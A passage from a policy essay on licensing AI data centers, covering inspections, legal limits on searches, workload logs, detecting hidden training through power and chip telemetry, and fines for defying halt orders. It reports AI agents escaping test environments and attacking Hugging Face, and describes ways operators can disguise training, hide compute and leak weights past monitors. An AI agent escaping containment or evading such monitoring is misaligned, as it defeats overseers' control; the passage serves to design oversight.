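American telecommunications regulators negotiate inspection rights with carriers during licensing. When a foreign-owned carrier asks the FCC for permission to connect international calls, a group of federal agencies known as Team Telecom reviews the national security risks. Team Telecom can insist on a security agreement before recommending approval, and the FCC then makes compliance a condition of the license. These agreements commonly let officials visit the carrier's premises, examine equipment and records, and interview employees. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables,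 agreed in 2003 to let officials into its network operations center on 30 minutes' notice.

The FCC can revoke the license of a carrier that breaks its promises to the government. In 2021 it revoked the authorization of China Telecom's American subsidiary, partly because the company had violated assurances it gave in 2007. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

Agreements of this kind suit AI data centers because officials can adapt each one to the site and its owners. They also carry a risk. Global Crossing's agreement required it to be able to carry out lawful surveillance for the government as well as protect its network. An AI license should forbid inspectors from using their access to collect customers' data for other purposes. Otherwise, foreign customers would have good reason to rent chips elsewhere.

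In Britain, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets Ofcom serve an "assessment notice" on a network provider to find out whether it is meeting its security duties. The notice can require the company to carry out tests, let officials onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, and make staff available for interview. The company pays Ofcom's reasonable costs. The power to require tests is the part most worth copying in data center licenses, because an inspector can learn more from watching a server rack shut down than from reading the shutdown plan. The procedure starts with a written notice, so it suits planned audits better than surprise visits.

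### What inspectors would do in a data center

Inspectors could start by counting the chips. They would compare the floor plan with the building, open randomly chosen racks, and check the chips' serial numbers against the company's declaration and purchase records. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors also install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips aren't removed.

Inspectors would then follow the network cables. The cabling shows which racks can work together on a training run, and a fiber that isn't on the plan might lead to an undeclared room next door. The cabling can also rule out some uses. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Such a group could answer users' questions in text but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. An inspector could confirm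 this arrangement without seeing any of the company's code.

Power meters would show whether racks listed as idle are idle, and whether the declared racks account for all the electricity. They are less useful for finding small discrepancies at big sites. A 1 percent error at a one-gigawatt site is 10 megawatts, which is enough to power H100s that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 13 months.

To check the workload log, inspectors could pick a rack and a time and ask what the rack was doing. If they choose the present, they can compare the answer with what the rack is running. For a past time, they can compare the log with the rack's power readings and network traffic from that time. They should take these from the separately networked meters, which the cluster's software cannot alter.

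Finally, inspectors would interview staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well because they have strong precedents and can reveal many kinds of violation. The Peach Bottom case supports this, since the NRC learned about the sleeping operators because someone reported them, and no instrument in the plant would have raised an alarm. Engineers may know that a job labeled "inference" is really training, but they are unlikely to mention it in front of their manager. The license should let inspectors interview employees in private and bar the company from punishing them for what they say.

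### How many racks to check

Nobody can open every rack at a large site in a day, but inspectors don't have to. Suppose 1 percent of the racks contain chips, or run jobs, that differ from the declaration. A random check has a 99 percent chance of landing on an honest rack. The chance that *n* checks all do so is 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5 percent at 299 checks. So 299 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misdeclared rack. In general,

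checks needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − share misdeclared)

The number of checks barely depends on the site's size. If Colossus 2 had 8,000 racks, inspectors would need about 293 checks instead of 299, because they never open the same rack twice. At ten minutes a rack, 299 checks take about 50 hours, so five teams could finish in about ten hours.

Whether 1 percent is the right target depends on what the hidden racks could do. With 8,000 racks, each would have the computing capacity of about 138 H100s. The table uses the earlier formula for the length of a training run.

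| Share misdeclared | Racks | Time they need for a 10^26 FLOP run | Random checks for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 400 | 53 days | 59 |
| 1 percent | 80 | 9 months | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 8 | 7 years | 2,995 |

At this site, 299 checks seem about right. Looking for a group of only eight racks would take about 2,500 checks, after correcting for the site's total of 8,000 racks, but eight racks could not finish a training run of this size before their chips were obsolete. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a dangerous model, inspectors would have to look for smaller groups and check more racks.

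The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false declaration. If inspectors recognize only four in five of the false declarations they check, they need 373 checks. The calculation also assumes that they choose from a complete list. A rack in a locked room that isn't on the plan will never come up in the sample, so inspectors do the count and check the cables before they sample.

A company might also move the hidden job to racks that the inspectors have already visited, so 299 checks on one day are better than 60 checks on each of five visits, unless the visits are unannounced. A single visit with 60 checks has only a 45 percent chance of finding the job. Resident inspectors could make up for that by opening a few racks every day, since the company would have to keep the job hidden from them all year.

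### Secrets

An inspector walking through a frontier-scale cluster would see things that competitors and foreign governments would pay for, such as the network design, the names of unreleased models and the number of chips assigned to each. The model weights are the most valuable. Some customers' data, such as hospital records, would be confidential by law.

Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a country can restrict what inspectors see in order to protect commercially sensitive information, a procedure known as managed access. The restrictions must not stop the agency from getting credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear activity. A country that can't offer full access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

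In a data center, managed access could mean that inspectors leave their phones at the door and use instruments that stay in the building. They would not need direct access to the model's weights. To check which model is running, an inspector could have the company's machines compute its cryptographic fingerprint in front of them, then compare the result with the fingerprint on file.

Checking that a job was what the company declared is more intrusive. One method is to repeat part of the job and see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, which they say would be difficult to arrange between rival governments. It may be easier for a company and its regulator, who could use a small sealed cluster at the site that reports only "match" or "no match". If confidential computing is secure enough, it could also allow tests of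 a model's abilities by restricting the chips to code that both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets.

The inspectors could leak secrets too, and a person who regularly visits several rival laboratories would be an obvious target for spies. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authorization already faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. A license law could bar former inspectors, for a set period after they leave the regulator, from working for any company they inspected. The regulator should also move resident inspectors between sites every few years, so that they don't become too friendly with the people they watch.

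Each restriction leaves the regulator less sure of its conclusions. Suppose the company puts a tenth of its racks off limits because they belong to a defense customer. At our 8,000-rack site, those 800 racks could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 26 days, and inspecting all of the other 7,200 would not reveal it. The regulator would have to rely on measurements from outside the locked area, such as power and data traffic, or ask inspectors with military clearance to go in.

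Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for verification methods that are not ready yet. Most of the methods they surveyed in 2024 needed years of further research. For instance, inspectors with temporary access to the code could record the power readings of jobs they had identified and use the recordings to recognize similar jobs later. A company that wants fewer inspections therefore has a reason to help develop the hardware that would replace them.

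### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to admit a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, even though a federal statute authorized the inspection. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but it also held that an inspector can get a warrant without evidence of a violation, by showing that the agency chose the business under a neutral plan. A published schedule or a random draw among licensed data centers would probably qualify.

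The Court makes an exception for industries that the government already regulates closely. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicle parts. The Court allowed it because junkyard owners know they are in a closely regulated business. It set three conditions for such searches:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
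- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law must give owners the protection a warrant would, by telling them that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

A government lawyer could make a good case that an AI license meets all three requirements, since inspections need to be unannounced when a company can stop a job in minutes, and the license can spell out their limits. It would be harder to show that AI data centers are a closely regulated ​industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. It noted that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries, namely alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Los Angeles hotels also needed a license, but the Court did not think that was enough to make them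 closely regulated. It added that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public.

AI data centers differ from hotels on the last point if judges accept that the models inside can be dangerous. But the United States has no history of regulating these data centers closely, and a new licensing law would not immediately create one. The clause should therefore be valid even if the exception does not apply.

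The city's mistake in *Patel* was to punish hotel owners who refused to show their registers, without first giving them a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court noted that a police officer who feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing. Similarly, if a data center company turned inspectors away, the regulator could use the hold in the halt clause sketched earlier to protect the records and weights while a judge considered the objection, preferably the same day. A job could still stop during the hold, so the inspectors might lose the chance to see it running and have to rely on the logs and meter readings.

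### Access as a condition of the license

The Fifth Amendment raises a separate problem, because it requires the government to pay for private property it takes. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that the rule took the farmers' right to keep people out, so the state owed them compensation. By the same reasoning, a law that simply gave officials free access to private data centers might be a taking.

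The Court said the government can require access as a condition of a permit, license or registration, as long as the access is connected to the reason for licensing and roughly proportionate to it. It expected reasonable health and safety inspections to pass this test without difficulty, and gave inspections of nuclear material as one example.

A license clause therefore has a better chance in court than a demand for entry without one. The company agrees to inspections before it switches on its chips, and the license specifies who may inspect, for what purpose and within what limits. Both help show that a search is reasonable and that the access is not a taking. The link between inspections and the license's purpose is easy to demonstrate, since a government that could refuse a license because a site might train something dangerous can surely check what the site is training. Copying all the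 company's software would be harder to defend as proportionate.

A data center company could still argue that running computers on its own land is an ordinary right, and that the government cannot demand access in exchange for permission to exercise it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which farmers had to give up part of their crop. But the government has the better argument, because nuclear and drug companies also own their land, and *Cedar Point* approved inspections of both industries. A resident inspector's permanent office is more open to legal challenge than a visit because it occupies space all year. The government could avoid that dispute by paying rent on the office's 250 square feet.

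Consent also has to come from the right company. The Supreme Court decided in *Chapman v. United States* (1961) that a landlord could not consent to a search of a tenant's house. Similarly, a data center's landlord might be unable to consent for the cloud company renting the building, and the cloud company might be unable to consent for a developer. The contracts that the license requires among these companies should therefore include each one's consent to inspections.

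### What European and British officials can do now

The European Commission can already examine AI models, though this power wasn't designed for data centers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model to investigate Europe-wide risks, or to determine whether a company is complying when the company's documents don't settle the question. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a company that refuses.

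Article 92 does not mention entering a building. A regulator needs access to both the model and the data center. Experts with access to a model can test its abilities, but that access doesn't show them how many chips the company has or whether another model is training in the next hall. Inspectors in a data center could count every chip and still know little about what the model can do.

The Commission may soon use its powers against Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models. The Next Web also reported that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing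 outside the law. A data center license would avoid that dispute if it covered every computing job at the site, including research.

Britain's government is seeking broader powers. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on October 12 that ministers "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage AI's risks. He promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper, the clause is meant to help find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

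Smith says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. It could apply to companies anywhere in the world. If a British energy company or data center uses an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier and so come under the bill.

Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it. Smith also worries that Britain, which depends on American and Chinese models, will get those models later. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union.

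The complaint about scrutiny is fair, especially as the details will come in later regulations. The figures on delays are weaker evidence because they predate the clause and cannot show how much delay inspections would add. An inspection right limited to large clusters in Britain would also give a foreign developer little reason to hold back a model that runs elsewhere.

The clause applies worldwide, but it gives British officials no right to enter an American data center. In Britain, it might not cover developers that are still training their first model, since they may not supply an essential business yet.

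Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute could do some of the work. Narayan says the government institute has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models independently, but few of them are likely to have traced cables or read power meters. Placing two resident inspectors at each of 20 sites would take 40 people, so the regulator would have to hire and train most of its inspectors before the first license took effect.

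## Workload logging

Even resident inspectors see only a small part of what a large site does. The workload log records the rest, and in an emergency officials would use it to find the job they need to stop. But the licensee writes the log, so the license also needs to include ways to catch false entries.

### What to record

Suppose a developer rents 30,000 H100s for ten days to train a model. The log entry might look like this:

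| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 H100s, with a list of the racks |
| Start and end | 9:00 on March 2 to 9:00 on March 12 |
| Customer | The developer's registration number |
| Declared purpose | Training a new language model, about 10^25 FLOP |
| Network traffic | Data sent between racks and out of the building, with the outside addresses |
| Power | 42 megawatts on average, including cooling |
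| Saved weights | A cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint |

An auditor can check some of these entries against others. For example, 30,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed do about 10^25 FLOP in ten days. If the company declared only 10^24 FLOP for that period, which is about one day of work, the auditor would ask what the chips were doing for the other nine days.

A common type of fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, however large the model is. Nobody can work out the weights from it, but it commits the developer to one version of the file. The developer should send the regulator each fingerprint when it saves the checkpoint, because if it could wait months, it could substitute another file. A fingerprint would also identify an exact copy of a stolen model, but if a single number in the copy were changed, the fingerprints would no longer match.

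### Billing records, telemetry and transcripts

Cloud companies already keep the simplest kind of log, a billing record that lists the customer, the number of chips and the hours. The chips and hours can be used to calculate the most computing the customer could have done. For example, a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days cannot exceed about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, even at the chips' full speed. Billing records can therefore rule out a 10^26 FLOP training run for most customers. They contain little information about the work itself, and a company that uses its own chips may not have billing records.

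Telemetry consists of readings from the chips, such as temperature, memory use and power. It can help an auditor tell training from inference, but not a harmless model from a dangerous one.

A training transcript is a full record of a run, including its data, code, settings and checkpoints. An inspector with a transcript and enough chips can check the run by repeating part of it. A transcript is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, but it contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal.

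A license could require billing records and telemetry for every large job, and transcripts only for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The developer would keep the transcript and send fingerprints of it to the regulator.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that auditors of the largest data centers receive detailed, anonymized usage reports and compare them with what inspectors find. Anonymity could make the reports much less useful, because auditors couldn't add up the jobs that one developer runs at several cloud companies. The regulator could solve this by giving each developer one ID number to use at every cloud company and keeping the list of names separately.

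### How much storage a log needs

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, once a second. Nine readings, a time and a chip number fit into about 100 bytes. For 100,000 chips, that comes to

100,000 × 100 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 864 gigabytes a day

or 315 terabytes a year. A 28-terabyte hard drive costs about €500, so a year of telemetry would fit on 12 drives costing €6,000.

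Recording what the chips produce takes far more space. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that everything 100,000 chips sent to users in a year would fill 1,260 petabytes. Even with the very wasteful format this assumes, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

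Storage is a serious problem only for raw recordings from fast electrical sensors. A sensor that takes ten million two-byte readings a second on each of 100,000 chips would produce 173 petabytes a day. The sensors would have to analyze the signal on the spot and store only the results.

### Repeating part of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early plan for checking logs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of every training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask for the transcripts of the runs that led to those weights, and repeat parts of each run. A developer would find it hard to invent a false transcript, because the training it described would have to produce weights that matched a fingerprint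 already on the chip.

Inspectors could check a transcript by repeating only part of the run. If our 100-megawatt site saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes during a 41-day run, the run has 1,968 segments. By the formula for inspecting racks, repeating 59 random segments gives a 95 percent chance of catching a transcript that is false in 5 percent of them. This takes only 3 percent of the original computing, but an inspection cluster with a hundredth of the chips would need 123 days to do it. It would be better for the regulator to request pairs of checkpoints five minutes apart, at moments the developer cannot predict. The small cluster could repeat 59 of those intervals in about 20 days.

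Under Shavit's plan, a developer without a matching transcript could say that the chip had been doing something other than training, and inspectors had no reliable way to check. Several experiments in 2026 addressed this problem.

### Telling training from inference

Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results roughly once a second, and their power use rises and falls each time.

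Rahman and Tajdari tested whether software could recognize training from the nine counters alone. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, totaling about 117 chip-hours. The software classified 98.2 percent of the runs correctly. It missed 1.1 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the software in response. The hardest disguises were designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the software. When Rahman and Tajdari had not prepared for one of these disguises, they detected 43 to 87 percent of the training. When a job used several chips, they detected at least 99.6 percent. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, although none of their tests used more than eight.

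The main weakness of this method is that the operator's own software reports the readings and could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an H200, a newer relative of the H100. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, using 930 five-second recordings that covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. In a further 680 recordings of disguised training, it detected at least 99 percent of the training under three disguises it had not seen before, but only 48 to 88 percent under a fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when a model's weights change raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

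Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach on the same type of chip. The software learned what the declared work looked like and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. In 23.4 hours of recordings with a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but a regulator would still have to wait until many chips raised alarms together before acting.

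This method also relies on an honest sample of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the sample, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would quickly notice the mistake. Including training in the sample was worse, because the software then missed hidden training and raised no false alarms on honest work that would alert an inspector. Inspectors should choose and supervise the sample jobs themselves. They could also occasionally run known training to test the alarm, though Kimpson found that this does not expose every bad sample.

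A single power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether such a meter could detect training runs. Their method follows the rhythm of training even when it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. It also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the periods without a large training run, which would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

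The best disguise hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, Kimpson and colleagues still detected at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with false alarms in 0.1 percent of honest runs. In small-scale tests, a developer using the disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model. But nobody has yet tried the detection method on a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

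A regulator would also need to coordinate this method with grid companies, which want data centers to smooth out these power swings. Batteries that smoothed them well would make the rhythm undetectable at the edge of the site, so the regulator's meter should be between the batteries and the racks.

### Why a power meter cannot measure the amount of computing

An electricity bill does not show how many operations the chips have done, because the energy used per operation can vary widely with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage. An operator could run the declared work efficiently, overstate how much energy that work used, and use the difference for undeclared work.

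Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on A100 chips, the generation before the H100. They found a way to hide computing equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's full capacity without changing its total energy use. If the same share could be hidden at our 100-megawatt site, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 40 days. The upper limit on hidden computing fell to 5.9 percent when the verifier could repeat the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions. At that limit, the run would take about nine months.

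Power is therefore better evidence of the kind of work the chips are doing than of the amount. To establish the amount, the regulator has to account for the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of chip activity in which the operator subtracts the verified jobs and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

This is a demanding standard for a large site. The limits proposed earlier allowed 10^24 FLOP of unlogged computing in 30 days, which takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s. Our 100-megawatt site has about 50 million chip-hours in that period, so the log would have to account for 98.6 percent of them, or 99.9 percent at Colossus 2.

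### Checking that declared inference is genuine

Most of those hours may be inference, so the regulator needs to know that the company ran the model it declared. If the regulator gives that model the same question, the answer may differ from the company's even when the declaration was true, because models normally choose some of their words at random and tiny rounding differences between chips can change the answer.

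In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) gave the company and the checker the same starting number for the model's randomness. More than 98 percent of the tokens, the pieces of words a model produces, then matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect that a company had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. This matters for a license because a company could serve customers the compressed model and use the freed chips for secret training. A small change to a setting that controls randomness was harder to detect when the company and the checker used different types of chip.

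The company does no extra computing for this test, and the checker can process a finished answer about three to five times as fast as the company wrote it. A mathematical proof that the model had run correctly would be more certain but much too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. Repeating a sample of the work could also help an honest company catch bugs. Karvonen and colleagues mention one at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed.

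To choose the sample fairly, the regulator needs a complete list of the data that left the site. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would be attached to every outside data line and send the regulator a fingerprint of all the traffic. The regulator could later pick fingerprints at random and have the company reproduce the traffic in a secure facility. With 3,200 checks, it would have a 96 percent chance of catching a company that had misreported one record in 1,000, however much data the site sent.

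The device would also make it harder to smuggle out model weights, but not impossible. A company could hide data in small variations in its models' answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The device would not prevent secret computing whose results stay inside the building, and it works only if there are no other data lines.

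Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built a demonstration, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. According to a rough guess in the Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, governments might take around a year to put in place a package of measures that includes network taps and repeated outputs.

### False alarms across a million jobs

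If a regulator tests every job in the country and few are violations, a false positive rate of 3 percent means that most flagged jobs will be false alarms. Suppose officials test a million jobs that companies have logged as inference or other non-training work, and 1,000 of them are really training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the software would catch 989 of the 1,000, but it would also flag 3.06 percent of the 999,000 correctly logged jobs, or 30,569. Only about one flagged job in 32 would be a real violation.

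| Honest jobs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real violations among flagged jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06 percent | 30,569 | 1 in 32 |
| 1 percent | 9,990 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.1 percent | 999 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.01 percent | 100 | 9 in 10 |

If 20 sites each ran 500 jobs a day, they would run a million jobs in 100 days and produce about 306 false alarms a day. If each false alarm took an hour to check, the work would occupy 38 people full time, nearly as many as the 40 resident inspectors those sites would have.

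The easiest solution is to ignore small jobs. If only 2 percent of jobs use more than 1,000 chips, testing just those would produce about six false alarms a day. As with the limit on undeclared training, the regulator would have to count linked jobs from one customer as a single job.

Adding an outside power sensor as a second test would also reduce false alarms. If the sensor had the same error rate as the first test and its errors were independent, only about 935 honest jobs would fail both. In practice some errors would overlap, since both tests might misclassify an unusual but honest job as training.

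These numbers are rough because Rahman and Tajdari measured error rates on 30-second stretches of test jobs, and a real job may last for weeks. A flag should therefore lead to a question or a closer look at the job, and only rarely to a halt.

### What an operator could misstate

A dishonest operator could falsify any entry in the log, so the regulator's best protection is at least one relevant measurement from a source other than the operator.

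| False entry | Independent measurement |
|---|---|
| Busy chips logged as idle | Meters on the racks' electrical circuits |
| Training logged as inference | The rhythm of the power use and the traffic between racks |
| The wrong model named | Repeating a sample of its answers |
| Forged readings from the chips | An outside power sensor on the same racks |
| One developer's run divided among several customers | Payment records and traffic between the customers' chips |
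| An unlogged copy of the weights sent out | Fingerprints of the outgoing traffic |

The declared purpose is the hardest entry to verify, because training a model to predict how proteins fold could produce the same power readings as training one to break into computers. To tell them apart, the regulator would need to test a checkpoint, read the transcript or hear from an employee.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines six ways to verify how data centers use their chips. It concludes that a determined government could probably get around the sensors and the security features inside chips until engineers have developed them much further. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Cheating is easier to detect when a company is hiding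 it from its own government than when a government is hiding it from a rival, because a company can't stop its staff from calling the regulator and doesn't control the police.

### How long to keep the records

Telephone companies have long kept logs of this kind. US rules require them to keep billing records of long-distance calls for 18 months, including who called whom, when and for how long. A 2006 European Union directive went further and made companies keep data on calls and internet use for six months to two years. The EU's highest court struck it down in 2014 because it covered practically everyone, suspected of a crime or not, and did not properly limit officials' access to the data.

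Nuclear operators keep records much longer. In the United States, a reactor operator must keep the records its license requires until the license ends, unless a rule sets another period. The records must be complete and accurate in all material respects. Condition 6 of the standard British license sets a default retention period of 30 years. Such long periods make sense because a faulty weld may not cause trouble for decades.

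Different AI logs need different retention periods. Chip readings are mainly useful for catching a violation soon after it happens, so 18 months is probably enough. The entry for a training run and the fingerprints of its checkpoints should last for as long as anyone uses the model and for some years afterward, because investigators may need to trace a dangerous ability back to the run that produced it. Storage costs don't justify deleting anything sooner, since even 30 years of telemetry from 100,000 chips would fit on about 340 hard drives.

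The European judgment is a better reason for restraint. A log of which company used which chips reveals little about private individuals, but a log of people's chatbot questions would reveal a lot. The license should exclude the content of users' conversations from the workload log, and the law should specify who may search the log and for what purposes.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies would still have good reasons to object. A competitor could learn from the log when a developer started a large training run, how much computing power it used and whether it abandoned the run partway through. An investor could make money from the same information. The customer list would be valuable to any rival cloud company.

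Rahman and Tajdari argue that their nine counters protect privacy because they record physical effects, such as heat and memory use, without exposing the model or its data. That seems right for readings taken once a second. Faster sensors are riskier. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights. This is another reason to analyze fast recordings on the spot and delete them.

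Making the log less precise is one way to protect companies. The daily report to the regulator might give only each job's category, such as training, inference or other work, and its size range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 chips. That would be enough to find jobs worth asking about. But a job near the top of that range could be almost ten times as large as one near the bottom, so the regulator could not use these reports to account for every chip-hour.

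The company could keep the full details in a sealed log and send the regulator a fingerprint of it every hour. If a judge later agreed there was good reason to open part of the log, the regulator could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had changed it. Very short entries can be guessed from their fingerprints. Cankaya and colleagues point out that someone could guess a single word by computing the fingerprint of every word in the model's vocabulary. An entry that could only be "training" or "inference" would be even easier to guess. Adding a long random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint solves this, provided the company keeps the number secret until someone has the right to open the entry.

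American law on phone records offers a precedent for opening logs only when there is a reason. In 2015, Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and left the records with the phone companies. With a court's approval, the agency could still search for a particular number.

A similar search would have been useful in July, when OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. The regulator could have asked every licensed site which of its racks, if any, had contacted Hugging Face's servers during the attack. Many innocent customers use Hugging Face, so the regulator would have had to limit the search to particular servers and times. Unless the agents had attacked through other companies' computers, the search might have produced a short list within hours, without anyone reading the rest of the logs.

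Sealed logs have a serious weakness, because nobody looks at them until something else raises suspicion. The coarse reports and power sensors would have to provide that first warning. In an emergency, officials could open the relevant entries at once and seek a judge's approval within 24 hours, as with the halt orders described earlier.

In the longer term, hardware might reduce the need to open logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes security processors that could combine records from many chips and confirm, for example, that a training run had stayed below a limit, without revealing its exact size.

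A company that keeps its own sealed log can't change it undetected, but can delete it and blame a fire or a software fault. An independent custodian could hold a second copy so that the log isn't lost. A presidential review group suggested a similar arrangement for American phone records in 2013, with either the phone companies or a private third party holding them. A custodian of AI logs would attract spies, just as an inspector who visits rival laboratories would. The company should therefore encrypt the copy before sending it, so that the custodian can preserve the log but not read it, and give a court a spare key.

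## Penalties, court challenges and compensation

Logs and meters can show that a company kept computing after a halt order, but they can't make it stop. An official could go to the site and shut off the power with the key in the electrical room. More often, the regulator will depend on the company to obey, and a company that dislikes the order will weigh what it would lose by stopping against what it would lose by refusing.

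### When defiance would pay

Under the US House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could owe fines of up to $2 million a day if it lacks the required shutdown capability and up to $20 million a day if it defies an order.

The smaller fine is probably large enough to make companies prepare. Three days of fines would cost more than the earlier estimate for the yearly six-hour drill at Colossus 2, so a company would gain little by neglecting to prepare.

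The larger fine is too small. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimated the annual revenue from a gigawatt of AI computing. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centers. The table converts their figures into daily revenue.

| Use of a one-gigawatt site | Revenue a year | Revenue a day | $20 million as a share of a day's revenue |
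|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips at $3 an hour each | $12 billion | $33 million | 61 percent |
| Microsoft's capacity for OpenAI | $14 billion | $38 million | 52 percent |
| Renting out scarce capacity at short notice | Up to $50 billion | $137 million | 15 percent |
| Selling the output of the best models | Over $100 billion | $274 million | 7 percent |

The last figure comes from a simulation, and a site with too few customers would earn less. But even on the lowest estimate, a company would make more money by defying a suspension than by complying. It has already bought or rented the chips, so stopping saves little except electricity, which costs about $1.4 million a day at $60 a megawatt-hour. After paying the maximum fine, a company renting out chips would keep about $11 million a day, and one selling the output of the best models would keep about $250 million.

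The fine also applies to the company as a whole, not to each site. If a company were ordered to withdraw a model that ran on three gigawatts of chips, it might lose over $800 million a day by obeying but owe only $20 million for refusing.

A developer earns nothing from training until the model is ready, but the incentive to defy an order can be just as strong. A gigawatt of H100s completes a 10^26 FLOP run in about four days, so a developer that defied an order for the whole run would pay about $80 million in fines, and one with a day left would pay $20 million.

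The bill treats a violation as if it never happened if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report, but a company whose shutdown software failed during an emergency could use the same exemption to avoid a penalty of up to $600 million. The exemption should not apply to halt orders.

A better fine would be twice the revenue the site earned while defying the order, which the regulator could calculate from billing records. Defiance would then lose money unless the company thought it had about an even chance of never paying. For training, the law could base the fine on the market rent of the chips and set a minimum high enough to deter a developer that has almost finished.

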